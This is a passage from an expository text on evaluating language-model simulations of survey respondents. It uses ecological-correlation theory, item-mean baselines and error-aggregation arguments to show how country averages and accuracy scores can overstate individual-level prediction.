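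The Duncan–Davis bounds avoid these assumptions. Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of an area, and a fraction T of the area's residents have some property. By the formula in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018), the fraction of the group with the property must lie between

max(0, (T + p − 1)/p) and min(1, T/p).

In Robinson's data for New England, the bounds put illiteracy among white residents between 2.5% and 3.7%, and the true figure was 3.6%. For Black residents, who were about 1% of the population, the bounds run from 0% to 100%, so the totals contain no information about their illiteracy rate.

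If a simulation matches a 52% vote share, its individual accuracy can be anywhere from 4% to 100%, which is a bound of the same kind. Narrowing it with Goodman's assumption means supposing that a person whose simulated counterpart answers yes is equally likely to really say yes in every country. This is false for a model that has learned only the country averages and assigns answers at random in those proportions. Among people with a simulated yes, the share who really say yes would be 80% in a country where 80% of all people do, and 20% in a country where 20% do. A sceptic has this kind of model in mind, and the assumption can't help to rule it out.

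### Splitting a correlation into two parts

To apply Robinson's argument to a simulation, treat each person's simulated answer as one variable and the same person's real answer as the other. Covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. When the people come from several countries, the covariance is a sum of two parts:

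total covariance = covariance of the country averages + average covariance within countries.

There is no third part, because people's differences from their own country's average always add up to zero within that country.

Robinson gives the corresponding equation for correlations. Let s be the fraction of the variance in simulated answers that lies between countries, and h the same fraction for human answers. Then, rearranging his equation,

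r(all individuals) = √(s·h) × r(country averages) + √((1 − s)(1 − h)) × r(within countries).

Suppose countries account for 10% of the variance in human answers, so that h = 0.1, and a model gives every respondent the exact average for his or her country. The correlation across country averages is 1.0. Since the simulated answers differ only between countries, s = 1, the second term disappears, and the correlation across all individuals is √0.1, or about 0.32. Within a country the simulated answers don't vary, so they can't be associated with anything. (Strictly, the correlation there is undefined.)

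Other simulations with perfect country averages score very differently:

| Simulation | Across country averages | Across all individuals | Within countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone gets the country average | 1.0 | 0.32 | None |
| Human spread, answers shuffled within each country | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Human spread, each person on the opposite side of the country average | 1.0 | −0.80 | −1.0 |
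| Every answer correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The correlation across country averages doesn't distinguish between these two simulations. The correlation across all individuals does better but can still mislead. A model that can't distinguish any two people in the same country scores 0.32, which would pass in much of social science as evidence of some skill at predicting people. That is also higher than the score for the shuffled answers, although neither simulation has any information about individuals beyond where they live.

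The equation also explains why Robinson's ecological correlations grew with the size of the areas. Merging states into regions leaves less of the variance between areas, so s and h fall. The individual correlation between race and illiteracy stays at 0.203 however the areas are drawn. The correlation within areas rises somewhat as areas become more mixed, which lowers the ecological correlation, but in Robinson's analysis the fall in s and h has the larger effect. He also showed that an ecological correlation can equal the individual one only if the average correlation within areas is at least as large as the correlation in the whole population, and he thought the evidence was against this.

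### A test in thirty European countries

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, measured a simulation's between-country and within-country correlations on the same respondents. The human answers came from the European Social Survey, from which Wang drew 685 respondents in each of 30 countries to match the smallest national sample. Two small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 questions for each respondent on subjects such as trust in the police, immigration, happiness and religion.

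The full profile gave 20 facts about the respondent, including country, age, education, income and position on the left–right scale. The model was prompted either to answer as that person or to predict the person's answer.

For each question, Wang correlated the simulated and human averages across the 30 countries. When Qwen received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country name raised it to 0.52. The country name alone also gave 0.52, and the full profile gave 0.44. Some of the additional facts lowered the correlation, particularly those about politics and income.

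Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.028 in all four combinations of model and prompt, and it stayed near zero whichever facts the profile included. So adding the country name greatly improved the country averages but not the predictions about individuals.

The profiles contained usable information about people's answers. Wang regressed the human answers on five facts from the profile: age, gender, years of education, household income and left–right position. The median correlation within countries was 0.210. The comparison with the models favours the regression, because Wang fitted it to the same answers it was predicting, while the models had to infer how these facts relate to attitudes.

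The models did especially badly on some of the questions where the five facts helped most. On how people feel about their household's income, the regression scored 0.47 and Qwen scored −0.148, even though the prompt gave the household's income decile.

Wang also ran the same simulation twice. Random variation between the runs made up 95% of the variance among simulated respondents from the same country. Two simulated Germans therefore gave different answers mostly by chance, rather than because one was a young student and the other a retired farmer.

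Qwen could reproduce an individual's answer when the prompt contained it. An early version of the profile stated how many people the respondent could discuss personal matters with, which was also one of the 42 questions. Across respondents from all countries, the correlation between simulated and real answers to that question was 0.854 with the sentence in the profile and 0.038 after Wang removed it.

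### What the country name contributes

National samples differ in age, education and much else, so a model could get the country averages right by responding to these differences, without using the country's name. Wang tested this by giving every respondent a wrong country and leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. If the name didn't matter, this change wouldn't reduce the model's accuracy.

Giving the wrong country name lowered the correlation somewhat. On the questions whose numbers run in the same direction as the wording, the median correlation with the respondents' own countries was 0.56 with the correct name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. Scoring the answers against the wrongly named country instead raised the correlation by only 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the answers had not simply moved to that country. The rest of the profile still held clues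 to the respondent's real country. A program that Wang trained to guess the country from profiles without the country name was right 29% of the time, against 3% for always guessing the same country.

In Wang's interpretation, the name triggers a "country-level assumption", a single expectation about the country that doesn't change with facts about the respondent. The expectation might come from survey results in the training text or from national stereotypes, and the experiment can't separate the two. The source doesn't matter for claims about individuals, because neither one distinguishes one Finn from another.

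Much of the apparent failure on country averages came from the answer format. For 39 of the 42 questions, the prompt gave a range of numbers without explaining which end meant what. On 13 of the 42, a higher number means less of what the question asks about. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, ten of them among these 13. The correlation between its country averages and the actual ones was 0.82 for trust in the police and −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

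Wang then added verbal labels to the two ends of the scale for 22 of the questions. The median correlation across countries on these questions was 0.65, compared with 0.32 in a run with only numbers on the scale. The median correlation within countries rose from 0.010 to 0.079. This was the only change that improved the individual predictions, and the correlation was still far below the regression's 0.210.

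### Better country scores without better individuals

The correlation across all 1,260 pairs of averages, one pair for each question in each country, was 0.822. It is high mainly because the questions differ in scale and average answer, and it does not show that Qwen ranked countries backwards on some questions.

Even the more careful scores are easy to match without a language model. Wang predicted each country's average from the human averages of its regional neighbours. The median correlation across countries was 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 Qwen reached from the country name alone. The neighbour-based predictions were also much closer to the actual averages. Their median error was 5.6% of the length of the scale, against 18.0% for Qwen with the full profile, and they were closer on 41 of the 42 questions. This method requires surveys from neighbouring countries, but it ranks countries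 as well as the simulation does, even though it assigns one number to an entire country and so contains no information about differences between the people there.

The countries whose averages a model simulates best are not necessarily the ones whose individuals it simulates best. Wang ranked the 30 countries by the correlation between each country's 42 simulated and 42 human averages, and again by the average correlation for its individual respondents. Of the 435 pairs of countries, 232 were in the opposite order in the two rankings. Switzerland's correlation was 0.91 for averages but 0.014 for individuals, while Israel's was 0.75 for averages and 0.077 for individuals, the highest individual correlation of any country.

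Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, or 217, so Wang's result suggests no connection between the levels rather than an inverse one. Every country's individual score is also so close to zero that chance must decide a good part of the order. Switzerland's excellent averages would therefore not be a good reason to choose it for a study of simulated individuals.

### How far results from small models carry

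The median of 0.028 comes from two 2024 models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters and are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Wang's prompts also gave little detail. They were all in English, even for respondents who had answered in Polish or Greek, and did not name the parties people supported. Naming the ends of the scale improved the results, which suggests that the prompts caused part of the weakness.

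Suchecki and Florès found correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 for newer models, also with European Social Survey respondents. These results don't show a tenfold improvement in predicting individuals, because they used different questions and profiles, and because any correlation across people from several countries also reflects differences between those countries unless researchers remove them.

Robinson's equation applies to a model of any size. A more capable model might well predict individuals better, but it might also just predict each country's average more accurately. Its correlation across country averages would rise in either case.

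## How the average answer produces high individual accuracy scores

Comparing each simulated answer with the same person's real answer often doesn't avoid the problem with vote shares and country averages. People's answers to a survey question tend to be fairly close to the average, so a simulation that gives everyone the average answer will be roughly right about most people. It can therefore score high on individual accuracy without telling any two people apart.

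### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. Over three sessions, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other topics. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of these questions again, two to four weeks after the first time. The 88 questions came from 16 classic experiments on judgment and decision-making and from a study of what people would buy at various prices. Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to the other questions and had it predict their answers to these 88.

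For a yes/no question, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For other questions, the score is

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / length of the scale.

Predicting 4 for someone who answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 is off by 2 out of a possible 6 points, so it scores 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The twins averaged 71.7%. The participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached about 88% of the participants' consistency. A ratio of 1 means that the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them (Kinzinger and Hartmann, *Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). Park and colleagues reported a ratio of this kind, 85%, in the first version of their study.

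The twins' ratio of 88% overstates how much they capture of what anyone could predict about a person, because random guessing already scores 59.2% on these questions, or 72% of the participants' own consistency. The formula gives partial credit for near misses, and a prediction in the middle of the scale is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. If real answers covered a scale evenly, predicting the midpoint for everyone would score 75%, and it would score more if the answers bunched around the middle.

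Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this evaluation and added an item-mean baseline, which uses no information about the person and predicts each answer as the average of other participants' answers to the same question. The baseline reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins, even though the twins had each person's answers to hundreds of questions. The twins' figure differs slightly from the original one because of the reconstruction.

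### What an answer consists of

To see what the twins are missing, Ahn and colleagues divide a person's deviation from the item mean into three parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

The person signal is how much higher or lower than average someone tends to answer across all the questions. The person-by-item signal is whatever else is stable about their answer to a particular question. Together, these make up the stable signal. Noise is the part of an answer that changes when the person answers the same question again.

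The next table breaks down invented answers from four people, who rate on a 100-point scale how much they like coffee and opera. The item mean is 70 for coffee and 40 for opera.

| Person and question | Answer | Deviation | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, coffee | 100 | +30 | +5 | +15 | +10 |
| Ana, opera | 20 | −20 | +5 | −15 | −10 |
| Ben, coffee | 50 | −20 | +5 | −15 | −10 |
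| Ben, opera | 70 | +30 | +5 | +15 | +10 |
| Carla, coffee | 70 | 0 | −5 | +15 | −10 |
| Carla, opera | 30 | −10 | −5 | −15 | +10 |
| Dev, coffee | 60 | −10 | −5 | −15 | +10 |
| Dev, opera | 40 | 0 | −5 | +15 | −10 |

Predicting the item means, 70 for coffee and 40 for opera, for all four people misses by 15 points on average, so its accuracy is 85%. If the four people answer again and the noise is equally likely to be +10 or −10, half of the answers will stay the same and half will move by 20 points. The average change is 10 points, so people match their own earlier answers with 90% accuracy. The item means therefore achieve 94% of people's own consistency (85/90), although they contain no information specific to Ana, Ben, Carla or Dev.

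A single real answer can't be separated into these parts, because a settled opinion looks the same as a passing mood. Repeated answers from the same people allow researchers to estimate how much each part contributes to the variation between people, because the stable parts recur and the noise doesn't. In the table, the three parts have variances of 25, 225 and 100. The first two are stable, so they account for 250/350, or 71%, of the variance in deviations.

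Ahn and colleagues made this estimate for 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 that have ordered scales. The stable signal accounts for 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise, which includes changes of mind between the sessions, accounts for 38.8%. Of the 61.2%, the person signal makes up only 6.4 points and the person-by-item signal makes up the other 54.8. Most of the stable difference between people is therefore specific to the question, so knowing that someone tends to give high answers helps very little.

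### A score that leaves out the item mean

To test whether a simulation distinguishes people, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the real answer and the prediction:

d = real answer − item mean

d̂ = predicted answer − item mean

de-meaned R² = (correlation between d and d̂)².

The correlation covers all pairs of a person and a question. Predicting the same number for everyone on a question doesn't raise the score, because the real deviations on that question add up to zero and can't vary together with a constant. However, de-meaned R² ignores the overall scale of the predicted deviations, so it would be 100% even if every one were exactly half as large as the real one.

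No predictor can reach a de-meaned R² of 100% when people's own answers fluctuate. The best possible predictor would get the stable signal exactly right, so its de-meaned R² would equal the stable share of the variance, which Ahn and colleagues call the test–retest ceiling. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the ceiling also equals the correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions, which was 0.612 in Twin-2K-500. A person's earlier answer doesn't reach the ceiling because it also contains noise. Its squared correlation with the later answer is 0.612², or about 37%.

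The twins' de-meaned R² was 5.28%, about 9% of the ceiling. Squaring makes a weak relationship look even weaker, but the corresponding correlation of 0.23 is still far below 0.61.

Ahn and colleagues also estimated that the twins recover about a third of the stable person signal but only a tenth of the stable person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so most of what the twins miss isn't random.

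### Opposite conclusions from the same participants

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins of people from the same panel and reached a much less favourable conclusion in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, later published in *Science Advances* as *Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 studies on topics such as privacy, fairness, luxury goods and politics, with 164 preregistered outcomes. Some of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data. The team used GPT-4.1 and varied how much information it received about each person.

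| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full persona was about 128,000 characters long, while the demographic persona contained 14 facts. The full persona's accuracy was 0.002 higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. A prompt with no information about the person had an accuracy within 0.014 of the full persona's.

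The correlations measure how well the predictions distinguish between people better than the accuracy scores do, because Peng and colleagues computed them across people, separately for each outcome. Predicting the item mean for everyone would not improve the correlation. Prompts without personal information probably still produce some correlation because participants in different experimental conditions saw different versions of some questions. The full persona is clearly better than demographics by this measure, though its correlation of 0.197 is low.

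Correlation and accuracy can diverge widely. On a measure of feeling a lack of control, twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.105 and an accuracy of 0.892. With the full persona, the correlation rose to 0.555, but the accuracy rose only to 0.907. The twins had become much better at ordering people from low to high, and the accuracy score barely reflected this improvement.

The two studies' findings are compatible. By Toubia and colleagues' measure, the twins in the 19 studies look at least as good as the original ones, since their score of 0.748 is 92% of the participants' consistency on the earlier questions. Peng and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they compared the twins with simpler prompts and computed correlations across people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that benchmarks of held-out answers do not establish how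 much human data collection a twin could replace.

Using a correlation doesn't avoid the problem. Some researchers correlate one person's predicted and real answers across many questions, as Park and colleagues did in 2024. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so predictions that capture only this common pattern will correlate well with almost any individual's answers. Ahn and colleagues computed correlations of this kind for 1,567 participants in the 19 studies. The correlation with a participant's real answers averaged 0.350 for the twins' answers and 0.415 for the average answers of the other participants.

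### The item-mean baseline in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues then compared language models with the item-mean baseline in four datasets. The first two were Twin-2K-500 and the 19 studies, of which they could use 18. The third was the ANES, the survey of US voters that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3. The fourth was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Other researchers had trained a model called Socrates on 170 of these experiments, and Ahn and colleagues scored its predictions on the remaining 40.

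| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, Socrates | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The baseline is more accurate in all four rows, though the definition of accuracy differs somewhat between rows, so accuracy can only be compared within a row. The highest de-meaned R², on the ANES, is based on four questions. It comes mostly from ideology and party identification, where the model explained 21% and 19% of the variation between people, compared with 0.05% for patriotism. Ideology and party are closely correlated in the United States, and GPT-3 probably had one of them in its prompt when it predicted the other.

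It may seem odd that a model with some information about individuals does worse than a baseline with none. But weak information lowers accuracy if the model relies on it too much. Let r be the correlation between predicted and real deviations, and let k be the spread of the predictions as a fraction of the human spread. If the model gets every item mean right, its average squared error, as a fraction of the item-mean baseline's, is

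1 + k² − 2rk.

This is below 1 only if r is greater than k/2. In the 19 studies, the median spread of the twins' answers was 63% of the human spread, so their correlation would have to exceed about 0.32. A de-meaned R² of 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21. GPT-3's answers to the ANES questions varied almost as much as people's, so it would need a correlation of about 0.50, but it had 0.33. The correlations for the models in the other two datasets are also too low.

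This calculation is only approximate, because the accuracy scores depend on absolute errors, not squared ones, and because the models also got the item means wrong (by 8.6 points out of 100 on average in the 19 studies). It does show that a model can lose to the baseline and still have some information about individuals. With corrected item means and much smaller predicted deviations, the twins could beat the baseline, but only slightly, because a correlation of 0.21 allows at most about a 4% reduction in squared error.

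### Longer personas, other models and fine-tuning

Longer personas do help. In the 19 studies, de-meaned R² rose from 0.10% with no information about the person to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full persona. The highest R² achievable in these studies is uncertain because people answered the questions only once. If it is about 61%, as in Twin-2K-500, the full persona recovers about 9% of the person-by-item signal.

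Changing the model made little difference. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.19% and 3.44% with the full persona. GPT-4.1 reached its 4.44% at temperature zero, the least random setting. At the default temperature it scored 3.05%, within the range of the other models. None of these models is among the most capable of late 2026.

The personas contain information that the twins don't use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a statistical method for predicting from many variables, to the records from which the personas came. Its de-meaned R² was 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, about three times the language models' score, and 9.00% in the 19 studies, about twice their score. Like Wang's regression, it had the advantage of learning from human answers to the same questions it was predicting. But it explained only a quarter of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500,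 so the records probably also lack much of the information needed to predict people's answers.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, made the twins more varied, as real people are, but less like their individual counterparts. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and had it predict their answers in the new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini recovered 0.52%, compared with 5.67% for the original.

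These were only two attempts, and one was fairly light. The results from SocSci210 suggest that it matters whether the training examples include the questions the model will later answer. One version of Socrates scored a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on experiments from its training data and 0.73% on other experiments. GPT-4o-mini, which did not have this training, scored 1.77% on those other experiments.

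### How much of the signal is personal

The twins' predictions do contain some signal, and it is specific to the individuals they simulate. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times and recalculated de-meaned R² each time. The highest score was 0.036%, compared with 4.44% when the predictions were matched to the right people. If the predictions had reflected only the item means or the experimental conditions, reassigning them would have made much less difference.

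The twins do considerably better on the ten of Twin-2K-500's 49 questions that ask whether the participant supports a particular policy. On these, the person-by-item signal they recovered amounts to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, or roughly a quarter of the stable variance. On the 29 questions unrelated to the policies, they recovered only 0.4%, although people's answers contained nearly as much stable signal. On the remaining ten, which ask how much of the public supports each policy, they recovered 1.5%. The personas include party and ideology, which are relevant to policy support, but they may include nothing comparable about how someone reacts to a particular wording of a gamble.

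The item-mean baseline, like Kumagae and Kaneko's statistical baselines, needs human answers, which researchers don't have for a new question. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation. For someone who can't run even a small survey, a correlation of 0.2 may be better than nothing.

But a high accuracy score still isn't evidence about individuals, because the baseline can reach one without any information about the person. This is true even if nobody could use the baseline to make the prediction. Researchers can also compare the score with that of the same model without a persona, which requires no answers to the new question. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that a model without a persona answers many questions correctly because they have a common answer that it can predict.

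### Agents built from interviews

Park and colleagues, whose data were not among the four datasets, provide the best evidence that a detailed prompt can do much better than the average answer. The revised version of their study reports how often simulations by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the real person's answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes.

| Prediction | Agreement with the person's answer |
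| --- | --- |
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% of the participants' own consistency, so it makes more sense to measure progress from there than from zero. Demographics close about 5% of the remaining gap, the interview closes half of it, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

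In a further test with 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared the simulations with a generic one that received no information about anyone. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic one on 75% of answers and the real person on only 61%. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic one on 64% and the real person on 73%, so they clearly captured differences between people.

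These simulations probably do better than the twins in the four datasets partly because their prompts are closer to the questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and work, and the interviews covered many of the same subjects. Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with interview questions, but they estimate that the interviews still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. The survey-based simulations had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Personas that happened to touch on the question also seem to have helped the twins on policies.

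The quality of the model seems to matter less. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached 69.0% accuracy with the same interviews and survey answers. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy to 75.2%. With only demographics in the prompt, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed information about each person. A full two-hour interview may not be necessary, since simulations given a random fifth of the transcript still matched the person's answers 67.1% of the time.

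Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in these results. Park and two colleagues founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. A third colleague holds equity in Simile, and a fourth co-founded another company in the field. The researchers say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company was founded. Their preregistered plan did not include the combination of interviews and survey answers, which did best among the simulations without fine-tuning.

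The gains didn't extend to economic games, in which participants decided how to divide or invest real money. Predicting the sample mean for everyone missed their choices by 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations from demographics missed by 0.27 and those from interviews and survey answers by 0.29, while the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

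## When individual errors cancel in the total

A simulation that predicts individuals poorly can still give an accurate total if its errors average out. They do so only under certain conditions, which even perfectly random errors usually fail to meet in yes/no votes. Political scientists had much the same argument in the 1990s about whether an electorate could choose sensibly if many voters knew little about politics.

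### Three conditions

Let eᵢ be person i's simulated answer minus the same person's real answer. The simulated average then misses the real average by

error in the average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

The first condition is that the errors average zero across the population, though they needn't be zero for anyone in particular.

The second condition is that the errors are largely independent, so that knowing one person's error doesn't help to predict the next person's. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If each error has standard deviation σ, the sum of n errors has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The average therefore has variance σ²/n, and

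standard error of the average = σ / √n.

If individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 100 people is typically off by 3 points and the average of 10,000 people by 0.3.

Adding people doesn't cancel errors that tend to go in the same direction. If the errors average b instead of zero, the typical error in the simulated average is √(b² + σ²/n). With b at 3 points and σ still at 30, that is 4.2 points for 100 people and 3.0 for 10,000, and adding more people can't bring it below 3. Errors that people share have a similar effect, because averaging a thousand copies of the same mistake leaves it unchanged.

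The third condition is that the total is linear, meaning that each answer contributes to it in fixed proportion. Sums and averages are linear, but the spread of opinion, the share of people above a threshold, and the winner of an election are not. Suppose everyone in a population would answer 50, and a simulation gives half of them 40 and the other half 60. The average is exactly right, but the simulation wrongly puts half the population above 55 and shows disagreement where there is none.

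### Random flips pull a vote toward 50%

A yes voter can be simulated wrongly only as a no voter, and a no voter only as a yes voter. If a simulation gives every person the wrong vote with the same probability e, the larger side therefore loses more votes than it gains. When the real yes share is p, the simulation keeps p(1 − e) of the yes votes and adds (1 − p)e false ones, so

expected simulated share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

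At a flip rate of 0.15, a real yes share of 60% becomes 57%. Of 100 voters, 9 of the 60 yes voters flip to no, and 6 of the 40 no voters flip to yes.

| Real yes share | Simulated, e = 0.05 | Simulated, e = 0.15 | Simulated, e = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 51.8% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| 60% | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 66% |

If random errors flip votes on both sides at the same rate, e, the expected totals stay the same only when the vote is tied. Otherwise, the errors multiply the expected winning margin by 1 − 2e, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 14 points when e is 0.15. The expected winner stays the same as long as e is below one half, though chance can still reverse a close vote.

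A larger simulated electorate still gives a share of about 57%, while the real share is 60%. The added voters only reduce the variation due to chance, from about 1.1 points with 1,000 voters to about 0.04 with a million.

If a simulation gets 15% of people wrong but still reports the correct total of 60% yes, its error rate must differ between the two groups. It must be wrong about 12.5% of the yes voters and 18.75% of the no voters, which makes 7.5 errors of each kind per 100 people. A model that has learned the population's overall split can produce this kind of balance by assigning answers at random in that proportion.

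A researcher who knew that the flips were random, and knew the flip rate e, could recover the true share as p = (simulated share − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example above, (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.60. But the only direct way to measure the flip rate is to compare simulated votes with the votes of the same real people.

### From juries to electorates

The idea that a group can be reliable when its members are not goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each juror independently has a slightly better than even chance of reaching the correct verdict. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 jurors is right about 74% of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

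A jury has one correct verdict, which corresponds to p = 1 in the flip formula. The expected share of correct votes is 1 − e, which is above half whenever e is below half. Under the theorem, the majority therefore reaches the right verdict, but the vote share can still be far off. If jurors are right 51% of the time, they will split about 51 to 49 when the correct split is 100 to 0. The theorem also applies to people who are all trying to answer the same question correctly, whereas in a simulated electorate the correct vote for each simulated person is whatever their real counterpart would choose.

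Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro applied similar reasoning to public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They argued that a person's survey answers vary at random around an underlying preference, and that these variations cancel across the population. The public's average opinion could then be stable and meaningful even if many individual answers were neither.

On a rating scale, individual errors cancel if the three conditions hold. With yes/no questions, random answers pull the yes share toward 50%. Suppose 30% of people answer by tossing a coin and the rest split 60% yes to 40% no. The yes share is 42% from the people with opinions plus 15% from the coin tossers, or 57% in total. A flip rate of 0.15 gives the same result, because half of the coin tossers give an answer that matches their own view by chance.

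In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Larry Bartels gives the standard objection to what some of his colleagues call the "miracle of aggregation". Voters' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because thousands or millions of people may misunderstand the same fact or see the same persuasive advertisement. Their errors then push the result in one direction.

### Testing cancellation among real voters

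Bartels tested this objection in *Uninformed votes* (1996), using surveys taken after the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He set out two hopeful hypotheses. The first was that uninformed voters use cues and shortcuts to vote as they would if fully informed. The second was that, if they don't, their individual deviations cancel out across the electorate.

For each election, he used a probit model to estimate how the votes of people with given social and demographic characteristics depended on how informed they were about politics. A probit model is a form of regression for choices between two options. He then calculated how likely each respondent would have been to vote for each candidate if fully informed. In effect, he based these estimates on the votes of well-informed people with the same characteristics.

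Bartels rejected both hypotheses. The probability that an individual would vote for a candidate differed from the fully informed probability by about ten percentage points on average. Aggregation reduced these deviations considerably but did not eliminate them. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Across the six elections, the actual result differed from the hypothetical fully informed result by three points on average. In four of them, the difference was large enough to be strong evidence that the errors had not entirely cancelled.

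Aggregation reduced the error from ten points to three. If deviations of about ten points were independent and averaged zero, their net effect in an electorate of 100 million would be about a thousandth of a point. The remaining three-point error is thousands of times larger, so a substantial part of the error must have been common to many voters.

This conclusion depends on the benchmark, which Bartels had to estimate because nobody can observe how a person would have voted with more information. People who follow politics closely may differ in personality or values from others of the same age, income and religion, and the method would count the effects of those differences as effects of information. Researchers who simulate voters can measure their benchmark by asking the real people for their answers.

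Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy opinions. He used questions on more than forty policy attitudes from the 1988 and 1992 waves of the ANES to compare the public's measured preferences with estimates of what a fully informed public would have preferred. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, partly because political knowledge is low on average and partly because some groups have much more of it than others.

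The uneven distribution matters even if nobody's errors favour either side. Suppose an electorate has two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% favour a policy, and in the second 20% do, so overall support is 50%. If 10% of the first group and 70% of the second answer by tossing a coin, measured support is 77% in the first group and 41% in the second, or 59% overall. The errors are all random and independent, but the total gives more weight to the better-informed group's opinion.

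There is also contrary evidence. In 1996, Miller used ANES data to simulate two votes on each of several political issues. One was a referendum on the issue itself. The other was an election in which respondents voted for the candidate whose position they believed was closer to their own, though many were mistaken about the candidates' positions. The two votes still gave similar results, which Miller took as evidence of an effect like Condorcet's.

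Miller and Bartels examined different mistakes, so both could be right. People's mistakes about where a candidate stands can mostly offset each other even if those people share a tendency to favour the incumbent. Researchers have to test whether each kind of error cancels separately, for language models as well as for people.

Bartels also describes a more optimistic study of these elections by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who found that about 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched their own preferences. They asked whether 70% was "correct enough". If the other 30% were wrong at random, a 60–40 preference would become a 54–46 result and the right candidate would still win. If most of the errors favoured the less preferred candidate, that candidate could win instead. We therefore can't tell from the 70% figure alone whether the errors would change the outcome. Language models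 reached a similar accuracy in a study of Brazilian policy choices.

### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

The most direct evidence that language models can be wrong about many individual choices and still improve a total comes from work on augmented democracy. This is the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in many more decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports the Brazilian test that Gudiño-Rosero later included in his thesis. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from a list of 67, for example between curbing tax evasion and privatising more state-owned companies.

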